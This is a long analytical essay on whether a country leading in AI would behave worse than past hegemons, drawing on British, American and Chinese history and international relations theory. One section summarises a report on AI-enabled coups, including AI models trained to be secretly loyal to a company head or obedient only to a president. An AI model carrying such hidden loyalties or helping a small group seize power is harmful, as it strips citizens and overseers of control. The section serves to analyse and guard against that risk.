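The United States has never invaded a country that had nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Iran had none when American forces attacked them. The United States has put pressure on nuclear-armed countries in other ways, such as by imposing sanctions on Russia and restricting chip sales to China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine weapons worth tens of billions of dollars but did not send troops to fight, because President Joe Biden feared a world war.

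These countries differed in other ways, so nuclear weapons can't explain everything. The United States left most countries without nuclear weapons alone, and a weaker country can sometimes deter an attack without them. In 1994, when North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, Bill Clinton's government considered bombing its nuclear reactor. Much of Seoul, the South Korean capital, was within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in South Korea. Clinton negotiated instead. The threat to Seoul had protected North Korea much as the Soviet threat to Western Europe had protected Stalin.

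Libya had less protection. In 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed his forces during a civil war, and rebels killed him. North Korea, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

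## How China behaved when it dominated East Asia, and how it behaves now

China was the strongest state in East Asia for long periods before Britain defeated it in the Opium War, and its officials often say it never used that strength to expand. In 2010 Dai Bingguo, then in charge of foreign policy, wrote that China "never sought expansion or hegemony". The political scientist Victoria Hui (2017) quotes and disputes this claim in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*. If Dai was right, other countries might have less to fear from a Chinese lead in AI.

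### The tributary system

Historians call China's old arrangement with its neighbours the tributary system. A neighbouring king asked the Chinese emperor for investiture, or recognition as the rightful ruler. He also sent envoys to the Chinese capital with tribute, such as food from his country. The envoys performed the kowtow, kneeling three times and touching their heads to the floor nine times, to show that they accepted a lower rank. The emperor gave them silk, gold and other goods that were often worth more than the tribute, according to China Hands' *Evolutionary History of the Chinese Tributary System* (2025).

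The missions were also a chance to trade, negotiate and collect news. Vietnam sent 74 of them between 1368 and 1644, or one every 3.7 years on average (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018, *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*). A mission could include hundreds of people and typically stayed in Beijing for six months. China mostly left Vietnam's king alone, but its recognition strengthened him against his rivals at home, and he could ask the emperor for troops if they rebelled.

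China backed the ceremonies with force, but not consistently. The first Ming emperor, Hongwu, told his successors not to invade Vietnam, Korea, Japan or 12 other states, but he also threatened to invade Korea in a dispute over its northern territory. Japan stopped sending missions after the 1540s, and China didn't attack it. Korea had less choice than Japan. In 1637 the Manchus, who were about to conquer China and rule it as the Qing dynasty, invaded Korea and made its king kowtow to their emperor.

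Sometimes China only had to threaten force. In 1540 the Ming assembled 100,000 soldiers on the Vietnamese border during a dispute over who should rule Vietnam. One of the claimants, Mac Dang Dung, crawled across the border bareheaded with forty officials and gave up a small amount of territory. The army then withdrew.

### A long peace or a ruthless empire

In *East Asian International Relations*, the political scientist David Kang argues that this system kept the peace among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan for centuries. The smaller states accepted China's higher rank, and China let them run their own affairs, so they had little reason to fight about status. China's border with Korea has followed the Yalu River since 1034, and its border with Vietnam is essentially the one the two countries agreed on in 1079. But Kang also describes constant conflict between China and the nomadic and semi-nomadic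 peoples to its north and west.

In *Harmony and War*, a study of the Song and Ming dynasties, Yuan-kang Wang finds that Chinese leaders behaved much like leaders elsewhere. He concludes that they judged their enemies' strength shrewdly and expanded when they were strong, despite Confucian ideas about virtue and harmony. In *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016), Wang adds that the tribute system's hierarchy depended on power. Between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, China faced rivals as strong as itself and treated them as equals. From 1005 the Song dynasty even paid one of them, the Liao, a yearly sum in silk and silver.

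A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Wang's book accepts that he refutes the idea that China was pacifist, but points out that power doesn't explain well when China went to war. Wang considers the mid-sixteenth century the low point of Ming power, yet the dynasty took more than 20 years to give up its existing strategy against the Mongols and launched ten offensive campaigns in that time.

A third explanation, from Hui, is that Vietnam and Korea were hard to conquer. China had ruled northern Vietnam and part of Korea for centuries in the first millennium, and several later dynasties tried to retake them. Losses from the Sui dynasty's invasions of Korea between 598 and 614 helped bring down the dynasty. In Hui's account, each dynasty learned from its own defeats that it would lose less by keeping the peace.

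### Why the counts of wars differ

The Chinese army's historians have listed 672 wars between 1368 and 1842, according to *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System* (Hansen, 2011). Kang counts six major wars in nearly the same period. He warns in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (Kang, 2014) that the army's list includes minor incidents, some of which involved no force. In *The Puzzle*, the first chapter of his 2010 book, he counts only two wars among the four states whose long peace he describes. Hui adds a Chinese expedition to Vietnam in 1788.

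| Source of the count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kang | Wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan | 2 |
| Hui | The same, with the 1788 expedition | 3 |
| Kang | All major wars in East Asia | 6 |
| Chinese army historians | Recorded conflicts of any size, including revolts | 672 |

Wang classifies Chinese strategy in each period as offensive, defensive or accommodating, and he includes the campaigns against the Mongols that Kang's count of two leaves out. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who also included China's northern frontier, found that the Ming fought an average of 1.12 foreign wars a year.

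Kang's smaller totals depend on a sharp distinction between states that had adopted Chinese culture and nomads who hadn't. Hansen thinks there is little support for this distinction, since the Manchus and other northern peoples quickly mastered tributary diplomacy. Hui notes that Kang counts the Manchus as nomads before they conquered China and as Chinese afterwards.

Vietnamese records partly support Kang. He and his colleagues found 279 violent incidents in the royal annals for 1365 to 1789, and 69% of them were internal. They conclude that China "did not appear to figure prominently" in Vietnam's security concerns. But the Chinese state took part in 47 of the incidents, or about 17%, which is more than Vietnam's neighbours Champa and Laos combined. The paper gives the figure as 8.4% of entries, but that is China's share of all the participants listed, and most incidents had two. Many of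 the incidents involving China date from a single Chinese occupation.

Kang and Wang are partly answering different questions. China could have had long periods of peace with the neighbours that accepted its rank while constantly fighting those that didn't. Any account of how a dominant country treats other countries has to include both groups.

### Vietnam, the treasure fleets and the Dzungars

In 1400 a Vietnamese official, Ho Quy Ly, deposed the king and took the throne. A member of the old royal family asked China for help, and the Yongle emperor sent an envoy with troops to restore the dynasty. Vietnamese soldiers ambushed and killed them just over the border. The furious emperor sent 215,000 men and annexed the country in 1407. Le Loi, a Vietnamese landowner, fought the occupiers for ten years with guerrilla tactics. After he defeated the armies sent to relieve Hanoi in 1427, China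 withdrew its remaining 86,000 troops. Le Loi immediately offered to pay tribute, and China accepted.

Kang and his colleagues emphasise that the Vietnamese had asked China to intervene. But the Vietnamese wanted their dynasty restored, and China instead turned Vietnam into a province. This fits Wang's argument, because a strong emperor took the chance to absorb a weaker neighbour. The following centuries fit it less well, because China was still far larger than Vietnam but never tried to annex it again. When the Qing sent troops in 1788 to restore a deposed king, the new ruler drove them out, apologised and sent tribute, and the Qing made peace. It is hard to tell whether diplomacy, as Kang argues, or resistance, as Hui argues, kept the peace, because the Vietnamese used both each time.

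The Yongle emperor also sent the largest fleets in the world to the Indian Ocean. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven voyages to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa, some with about 27,000 men, and brought back envoys and luxuries. China founded no colonies along the route, although no navy there could have stopped it. But Zheng He did use force. He destroyed a pirate fleet in Sumatra, and after a battle in Sri Lanka he took a captured ruler to the Chinese capital.

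The voyages stopped because officials thought them a waste of money and the court was more worried about the Mongols. China later restricted private trade by sea and let its ocean-going fleet decay. It gave up an enormous lead at sea for its own reasons, which shows that a leading country won't always use its advantage to conquer. But this is little evidence of Chinese restraint towards a serious rival, because China had no such rival at sea.

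The Dzungars, western Mongols whose state covered much of what is now Xinjiang in north-western China, were a serious rival to the Qing and fought them on and off from 1690. In 1755 the Qianlong emperor took advantage of a struggle over the Dzungar throne to invade. When Amursana, a Dzungar leader who had helped him, rebelled, Qianlong ordered his generals to kill the men who resisted and enslave the women and children. The historian Peter Perdue, using a nineteenth-century Chinese estimate, reports that of about 600,000 Dzungars, 40% died of smallpox, the Qing army killed 30% and 20% fled. The Dzungar state disappeared, and many historians call the campaign a genocide.

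This is the strongest evidence against the idea of a peaceful China. Kang excludes it from his long peace because the Dzungars were nomads, but they also had farms, made cannon and negotiated with Russia. *Why a Powerful China Is Not Expansionist*, an essay from the Beijing business school CKGSB, argues that major expansion happened mainly under the Mongol and Manchu dynasties, and that the Han Chinese majority was much less expansionist. But the Yongle emperor was Han, as were the earlier emperors who conquered northern Vietnam and parts of Korea. The People's Republic has also kept nearly all the land that the Manchus took.

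### Wars since 1949

In 1971 Premier Zhou Enlai told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger that China once "had an expansionist tradition" and had attacked Vietnam, Burma and Korea. He said China's socialist system ruled out such aggression in future, according to Hui, but China invaded Vietnam in 1979.

The Communist government had already used force several times. It took control of Tibet in 1950 and 1951 and fought American-led forces in Korea from 1950 to 1953. China and India had argued for years over their Himalayan border, and in October 1962 Chinese troops attacked and quickly routed the Indian army. A month later China declared a ceasefire and withdrew from most of the land it had captured in the east. It kept Aksai Chin, a high desert in the west crossed by a road between Xinjiang and Tibet.

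In February 1979 China sent more than 200,000 soldiers into Vietnam, a Soviet ally that had just overthrown the Chinese-backed government of Cambodia. Chinese leaders said they wanted to teach Vietnam a lesson. The Chinese army captured several towns, lost thousands of men and left within a month. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. China and Vietnam continued to clash along the border in the 1980s, and in 1988 Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a fight over a reef in the Spratly Islands.

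China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, although its economy and armed forces have grown enormously. It has also settled many disputes peacefully. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel studied 23 territorial disputes China had after 1949 and found that it offered compromises in 17 and used force in six. It was not always the stronger side when it fought. In 1950 it attacked a nuclear-armed country when it had no nuclear weapons itself, and in 1969 its soldiers ambushed Soviet troops on a disputed river island.

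This record doesn't fit a simple rule that China attacks when it is strong. But many of its neighbours are harder to attack than they once were. India has nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. Some of China's restraint may therefore depend on American power, which a large Chinese lead in AI could weaken.

### Pressure without war

China has increasingly used its coast guard, military exercises and trade to get its way. It claims most of the South China Sea, including waters close to the Philippines and Vietnam. From 2013 it built about 1,300 hectares of artificial land on seven reefs. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China didn't intend to militarise these islands, but it later put missiles on some of them. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights across the sea. China rejected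 the ruling, and its coast guard has since rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them. Its ships also regularly enter waters around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China calls the Diaoyu. In 2020 a fight with clubs and stones on the border with India killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese.

Taiwan governs itself, but China regards it as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024. China has also held several large exercises around the island since 2022, including practice for a blockade. A Chinese attack would affect the island's 23 million people and, because of Taiwan's chip industry, the AI race.

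The economic pressure has had mixed results. In 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China restricted imports of its barley, wine, coal and other goods. Australia found other buyers for much of this and didn't back down, and China removed the restrictions over the next few years. China's export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, have been more effective because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. After China tightened these controls in October 2025, the United States suspended some of its own in return for a one-year delay of the new Chinese rules. The United States also uses trade to apply pressure, including by restricting sales of chips.

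China has used its harshest coercion at home. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, and birth rates there fell sharply as officials enforced limits on births. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China says the camps were training centres that helped to prevent terrorism. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that it flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. Xinjiang is the clearest evidence of how the Chinese state might use better AI against people it distrusts, though a government's treatment of its own citizens doesn't reliably predict its foreign policy.

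### What China wants

In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They conclude that China's leaders have limited, long-standing aims, mainly to protect their borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and care most about keeping their regime stable. They see no Chinese plan to take over from the United States. In an interview with NCUSCR (2025), an American organisation that promotes ties with China, Kang argued that a hostile American military posture in the Pacific is unnecessary and makes other problems harder to solve.

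Rush Doshi, who advised President Joe Biden on China, reads the Communist Party's documents very differently. In *The Long Game* (2021) he argues that since the Cold War ended, China has followed a strategy to displace the United States. He says China first tried to blunt American power in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis it began to build its own regional order, and from about 2016 it extended this effort to the rest of the world. Doshi expects China to seek global leadership by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

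Doshi and other scholars replied to Kang, Wong and Chan in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). One reply, published by ChinaMed (2026), a research project on China's role in the Mediterranean, argues that China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals haven't changed. Another, by Gruffydd-Jones (2026), calls the original article a much-needed challenge to the consensus.

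Public speeches are useful evidence because officials have to act on them and citizens may notice if they don't. But a government that planned to displace a rival would have good reason not to say so. Doshi also uses internal party texts and officials' memoirs, though he has to infer a single strategy from documents written over several decades. The two sides disagree less about Taiwan than about the world order. Even if China's aims are as limited as Kang, Wong and Chan describe, it could fight a major war over the island.

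Neither reading settles how China would behave if it led the world, because modern China has never done so. The empire dominated only its own region, and its rulers held very different beliefs from China's leaders today. Kang himself writes that the tributary system is "gone, never to return", and that few people now see China as the cultural centre of the world. Modern China's aims also developed while the United States was stronger, and they could grow if that changed, as American aims did after 1945.

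### China's plans for AI

China presents itself as a champion of shared rules for AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for international cooperation on safety, more open-source AI, help with computing and training for developing countries, and a central role for the United Nations. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

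On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and Xinhua doesn't mention the United States as a member. The agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for everyone. Xi told the opening conference that AI should bring "shared prosperity and common security", as reported in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

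These proposals would help poorer countries, but they would also help China. Open models and shared infrastructure would spread Chinese technology, and a rule against excluding countries from AI would undermine American chip controls. The 2025 plan sets no limit on how capable AI may become and creates no inspectors. China also has reasons to favour shared rules while it is behind. Similarly, in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy them. China's proposals are therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a lead, though they are good evidence of what it might accept now.

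China's armed forces are adopting AI quickly. The country's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, plan operations and control weapons. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included combat drones, uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Citing patents, tenders and research papers, Reuters reported the next month that the military was interested in buying systems built on DeepSeek's models, and that Chinese researchers were studying how such models could help drone swarms make decisions. These documents do not show that such swarms are in service.

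China has accepted a few limits on military AI. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to join the United States and about 60 other countries in endorsing a set of principles for military AI. China has also said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defines these as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that learn to exceed what their makers expected, so the ban would cover hardly any weapon an army would want to build.

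## Whether a country leading in AI would be more dangerous than past hegemons

Britain, the United States and China all used force more readily against weak countries than against strong ones. If one country had a large lead in AI, most others would be weak by comparison. Whether the leading country would treat them worse than past hegemons treated weak countries depends on why those hegemons behaved as they did. Political scientists have several theories about that.

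### What a dominant state does with its power

The economist Charles Kindleberger, who studied the Great Depression, thought the world economy needs a dominant state. Every country benefits from open trade and stable money even if it doesn't help maintain them, so smaller countries tend to leave the work to others. Only a very large country gains enough to do it alone. According to *Hegemonic stability theory*, Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought the strongest state sets up an order to serve its own power and security, and that the order becomes unstable as rivals catch up.

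American aid to Western Europe after 1945 fits Kindleberger's theory well, and Britain's open markets fit it to some extent. But Britain never took responsibility for the world's monetary system. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) also finds that countries had to negotiate and cooperate even when one of them dominated.

Judging by Eichengreen's model, a hegemon may be bad at enforcing rules. Suppose a country can take 10 from another by devaluing its currency, and each devaluation does 30 of damage, which the two countries share according to their size. If they are equal, a country that devalues gains 10 but bears 15 of the damage, so neither devalues. If one is three times as large as the other, the smaller bears only 7.5, so it devalues. The larger could win back its 10 by devaluing too, but it would bear another 22.5 of damage, so it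 puts up with the cheating.

In Ikenberry's *After Victory*, the winner of a great war can dominate other countries, withdraw, or accept limits on its own power in return for a lasting order. He thinks a bigger gap in power makes this bargain more attractive to both sides, and that democracies can make it more credible. NATO fits his theory. Britain made much less use of institutions like NATO, and imperial China demanded deference from its neighbours without binding itself to much. Ikenberry notes that the United States tried to stay as free of restrictions as it could. It also ignored the Security Council when it invaded Iraq.

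American behaviour has also changed more than American institutions have. Stephen Walt (2026) argues in *The Predatory Hegemon* that the United States treated its close allies well during the Cold War because it needed them against the Soviet Union. He argues that it became careless once it had no rival, and that under Donald Trump it has begun to extract concessions from both friends and enemies. In July 2025, for example, Trump imposed a 40% tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to get a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Walt expects this approach to fail because countries can turn to China and other powers instead. If one country had a commanding lead in AI, the others might not have that alternative. That country would also have less reason to accept Ikenberry's bargain, because a government that expects its lead to keep growing doesn't need to build up goodwill for a time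 when it is weaker.

John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, takes the gloomiest view. According to *Offensive Realism*, a review in the magazine America, he holds that every state would like to dominate the world, but that the difficulty of sending armies across oceans limits even the strongest to its own region. Once a state dominates its region, it tries to stop any other state from dominating another. Sempa (2002) explains that this is why first Britain and then the United States sided with the opponents of the strongest power in Europe or Asia. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* adds that, in Mearsheimer's theory, a strong enough state will go to war to finish off nearby rivals.

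The Qing dynasty's destruction of the Dzungars fits Mearsheimer's theory almost perfectly, but China's decision to give up its treasure fleets and the American decision to let the Soviet Union build a bomb fit it badly. Mearsheimer could reply that an American attack in 1948 would have been a poor gamble, but a theory that explains both attack and restraint as prudence is hard to test. Rosecrance (2011) objects in *War and Peace* that states sometimes leave power unused for reasons that Mearsheimer dismisses too quickly, such as democracy, ideology and trade. If Mearsheimer is right that oceans limit conquest, AI makes his theory more worrying, because oceans don't obstruct hacking.

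Monteiro's theory, that a lone great power tends to fight small countries with no protector, fits the recent American record best. After the Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained: "We don't have a patron anymore." Monteiro counted how often great powers fought wars against other states, treating each year of each great power as one case:

| Period | Number of great powers | Share of years at war | Wars per 100 years of being a great power |
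|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 4.2 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3.4 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 18.2 |

The last row covers only one country and four wars, and the war in Afghanistan accounts for 11 of that country's 13 years at war. Monteiro accepts that the period is too short to test his theory. Terhalle replies in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* (2011) that a world with one great power is more peaceful than Monteiro suggests, and that Monteiro overlooks domestic politics.

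Monteiro's idea also applies to periods with several great powers. Britain had strong rivals in 1840, but none could or would protect China from British steamers. Nobody rescued the Dzungars from the Qing either. A dominant state could attack most freely where no one could protect the victim, whatever the balance of power elsewhere. An AI lead would therefore be most dangerous if it removed what has made attack and conquest difficult and risky.

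### What held past hegemons back

Fear of retaliation held the United States back even before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. AI probably won't remove that fear when the rival has nuclear weapons and time to hide and guard them, though nobody could be sure of that without a war. Other countries have much less protection to begin with. Monteiro expects those that fear a hegemon to seek nuclear weapons, and the hegemon to consider attacking before they succeed. A wide AI lead would give more governments a reason to seek these weapons.

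Occupying a country has often been harder than defeating its army, as Ming China found in Vietnam and the United States in Afghanistan. Military planners often assume that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. By that ratio, Iraq, which had about 25 million people in 2003, would have required 500,000, but the American-led coalition usually had fewer than 200,000 foreign troops there. Surveillance software and armed robots could greatly reduce the number of people an occupier needs. In Xinjiang, software already helps China watch millions of people, but China also used large numbers of police and officials there, in territory it had controlled for decades. AI will probably make occupation easier, but an occupier would still need many people unless it had reliable robots in huge numbers, which no country has yet.

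A country that leads in AI might gain power over others without occupying them. Reddy compares AI to Britain's telegraph cables and warns that other countries could become "model-takers", whose companies and officials depend on foreign AI that its owner can restrict or withdraw. For now, countries have an alternative, as they did to the cables once radio spread. They can run open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody abroad can switch them off. The threat would become serious if the best closed models pulled far ahead of open ones, or if the leading country could also cut off the supply of chips.

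Needing allies restrains a leading country, and AI has so far increased that need. The American lead depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, so the United States would risk its lead if it drove those partners away. This dependence is well established and will probably last for years. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since Trump still threatened Denmark and other European allies over Greenland. If robots eventually let one country make everything it needs at home, its allies would lose much of their influence, but this prospect is far more speculative.

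Past hegemons also needed people willing to fight and to pay taxes. After 1815 the British Parliament refused to accept high taxes again, and in 1945 American soldiers wanted to go home. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said that invading a country today requires a great many people to cooperate. She expects AI to remove this limit. A billionaire or a government can't easily hire millions of people to do anything it likes, but with enough chips it could run millions of copies of an AI. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would also depend less on ordinary taxpayers.

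AI is more likely to weaken this restraint than the others, because many developers are deliberately trying to automate human work. The timing is uncertain, since armies still need people to build, repair and direct their machines. The restraint was also weak when a hegemon could make others fight and pay for its wars, as Britain did with Indian soldiers and taxpayers.

Public opinion and leaders' consciences have restrained powerful countries only some of the time. Public opinion helped end the British slave trade, and Truman's horror at killing civilians may have kept him from using the atomic bomb again, but neither voters nor legislators prevented the Opium War or the invasion of Iraq. People object most to a war when their own soldiers are dying in it, so they would probably object less if machines did the fighting. AI could help citizens find out what their government is doing or help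 the government mislead them, and it is too early to tell which it will do more. China's citizens have few ways to stop a war in any case.

### A coup in the leading country

Soldiers and officials can also refuse to help someone seize power at home. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI could do those jobs, a small group or even one person could take over without their support. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to do this. The report warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy, once AI was better than the top human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

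One person or a small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. An AI company's chief executive could train models to be secretly loyal to him, then sell them to the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it before anyone else had anything comparable.

Hadshar also describes a takeover without a coup. In it, elections continue, but party officials choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whichever candidate offers the best government handouts. A small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in. When Qureshi objected that people would be outraged to lose political power they had fought for, Hadshar answered that they would still have the vote, but it would matter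 less.

No one has used AI to carry out a coup, and almost everyone would have a reason to resist one. Hadshar thinks better AI tools might help large numbers of people organise against a powerful few. She said she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its 2025 level. The danger depends on AI that can replace most human workers. Many of the arguments that a lead in AI would bring domination depend on the same thing, so anyone who accepts them should also take the danger of a coup seriously.

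The risk of a coup weakens the claim that a democracy would be a safe leader in AI. A democracy's main advantage is that voters, courts and legislators can stop its rulers, and a coup would remove these checks without ending the country's lead. The lead would also make a coup more tempting. One of the report's authors suggests that the best route to world domination might be a coup in whichever country leads in AI. Other countries would be less able to help undo such a coup. As Hadshar notes, rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a regime that dominated the whole world would have no rivals.

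Safeguards could help, but some would protect against one group while strengthening another. If outsiders checked every model for secret loyalties, a company would find it harder to seize power, but also harder to build in a hidden off switch in case a government used its models for a coup. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that none can easily overpower the others.

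None of this makes an autocracy a safer leader. In China a small group already holds power without competitive elections or independent courts, so it would have fewer obstacles to overcome. Americans have more to lose from a coup, and more institutions that could prevent one. (In either country people might also lose control of the AI itself, which is a separate danger.)

### American wars and Chinese repression

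In February 2026 the American writer Robert Wright asked in his newsletter, Nonzero, whether American dominance would be good for the world even if the United States could reach it safely. He judged the United States and China by the United Nations Charter, which forbids a country to attack another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. By his count, the United States had broken this rule since 1983 in Grenada, Panama, Serbia, Iraq (twice), Iran and Venezuela. He left out cases he thought were legally arguable, such as the American interventions in Libya and Syria. He wrote that China had not launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

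Wright is a little generous to China, since he leaves out its 1988 fight with Vietnam over a reef. More importantly, the United States was much stronger than China throughout this period. China couldn't have invaded Panama even if it had wanted to, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the two countries' characters than it seems. Still, China has fought less since it became rich, though American forces in Asia may explain part of that.

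Supporters of an American lead, such as Amodei, answer that it matters more whether the leader is a democracy. They point to how China treats its own people. Wright accepts for the sake of argument that a Chinese lead would be especially worrying because China is an autocracy, but asks why an American lead wouldn't be worrying in a different way.

Democracy has not made powerful countries gentle abroad. The United States has spent more time at war than the autocratic great powers of the past. That is the opposite of what several well-known theories cited by Monteiro would lead us to expect, since they hold that democracies settle disputes more easily, choose wars they can win and fight shorter ones. Britain had an elected parliament and a lively press while it ruled India without the consent of Indians. Foreigners can't vote in a hegemon's elections, so its politicians have less reason to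 care about them.

But a government's treatment of its own citizens would become much more relevant if AI made it easy to rule other peoples. A country's domestic laws hardly affect people it bombs and then leaves, but people it occupies live under its police. In that case, China's treatment of the Uyghurs is a serious warning. An American occupation would at least face journalists, courts and voters who could object, as many did over Iraq, although they were too late to save a great many Iraqis.

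So Wright is correct that weak countries have good reason to fear an American lead, and since 1979 they have had more reason to fear an American attack than a Chinese one. The reply is more convincing about long-term rule, because people under Chinese control would have fewer ways to correct abuses or remove those responsible. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to an equally large Chinese one, as long as the United States remains a democracy, but it doesn't show that an American lead would be safe.

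### What three cases can't settle

Britain, the United States and China are famous because they became dominant, so they aren't a fair sample of states that sought dominance. States that tried and failed, including Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, look far more violent. Even a fair sample of three would prove little. Britain, the United States and China never tried to conquer the whole world, but if every hegemon had a 63% chance of trying, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of three would. The cases also aren't independent, since American power has probably restrained modern China.

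Past hegemons had smaller or slower leads than the one people fear from AI. Britain took generations to build its lead, and the American nuclear monopoly came suddenly but rested on very few bombs at first. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Napoleon, Hitler and imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their enemies could unite, and failed once they slowed down. A change over ten years would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than one over a few months. One reader added that the hegemon might be an AI company rather than a country, which would make the history of states an even poorer guide.

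Monteiro's theory doesn't cover the most extreme outcome either. It assumes that other states keep some freedom to act, and he writes that it would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad.

The closest historical parallels to a very large AI lead are the few times when a dominant state could easily remove a threat. Britain seized the neutral Danish fleet in 1807, and the Qing destroyed the Dzungars when they were divided. The United States had no such easy option against the Soviet Union. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that a country able to disarm its rivals easily might well do it, and that a very large AI lead could be more dangerous than anything in the three records. If the lead were only a year or so, most of the old restraints would still work. The leader would then probably behave much as the United States did after 1991, and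 the countries in most danger would be those with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally.

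## How rivals and other states might respond to a growing lead

If one country's lead in AI keeps growing, its rivals may try to stop it while they still can, rather than wait to find out how the leader intends to treat them. They may do this even if it has no plan to harm them.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments can usually find some settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that nobody can make a country keep its promises once it is much stronger than its rival, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This is the problem with Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards.

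Here is a simplified example (not Fearon's). Two countries dispute a territory that will yield 1 a year for ten years. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning a war now, and war would cost each side 1. Fighting is therefore worth 6 to the declining country and 2 to the rising one. Both would prefer to share the territory, with the declining country getting 6.5 over the ten years and the rising one 3.5.

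But suppose the declining country's chance of winning will fall to 30% next year. A war over the remaining nine years would then be worth only 1.7 to it, and its rival would have no reason to offer more. Even if the rival gave up the whole of the first year's yield, waiting would be worth 2.7, so the declining country attacks.

The declining state would wait if its chance of winning were going to fall only to 68%, because a year's concession would make up for that drop. Large, sudden shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than small ones. The state would also wait if its losses from war were 8 instead of 1, which is why nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive.

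Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that strong states usually start major wars because they expect to decline. His best-known example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would soon overtake them. Historians still disagree about how much that fear mattered. In an AI race, the declining side could be a trailing country that sees the leader pulling away, or a leader about to lose its monopoly.

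### How often power shifts and arms races end in war

Graham Allison of Harvard calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

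The political scientist Steve Chan and other critics object to how Allison chose the cases. Allison includes Japan's challenge to the United States before 1941, although the American economy was several times larger. He also includes Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, which hardly anyone expected to cause a war with Britain or France. Such a list can easily leave out peaceful changes that frightened nobody. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could be between about 50% and 90%. Neither of the two cases since 1945 ended in war.

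In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace tested whether arms races lead to war, using 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

Much of Wallace's result came from how he counted. He treated each pair of enemies in the two world wars as a separate case, so a few enormous wars supplied many of his 26 cases of war. His measure of an arms race multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth, so one country arming very fast could be enough to count as a race. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined the related disputes and counted a race only if both sides were building up quickly. He found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up became wars, and that ten of the 13 wars in his data did not follow one.

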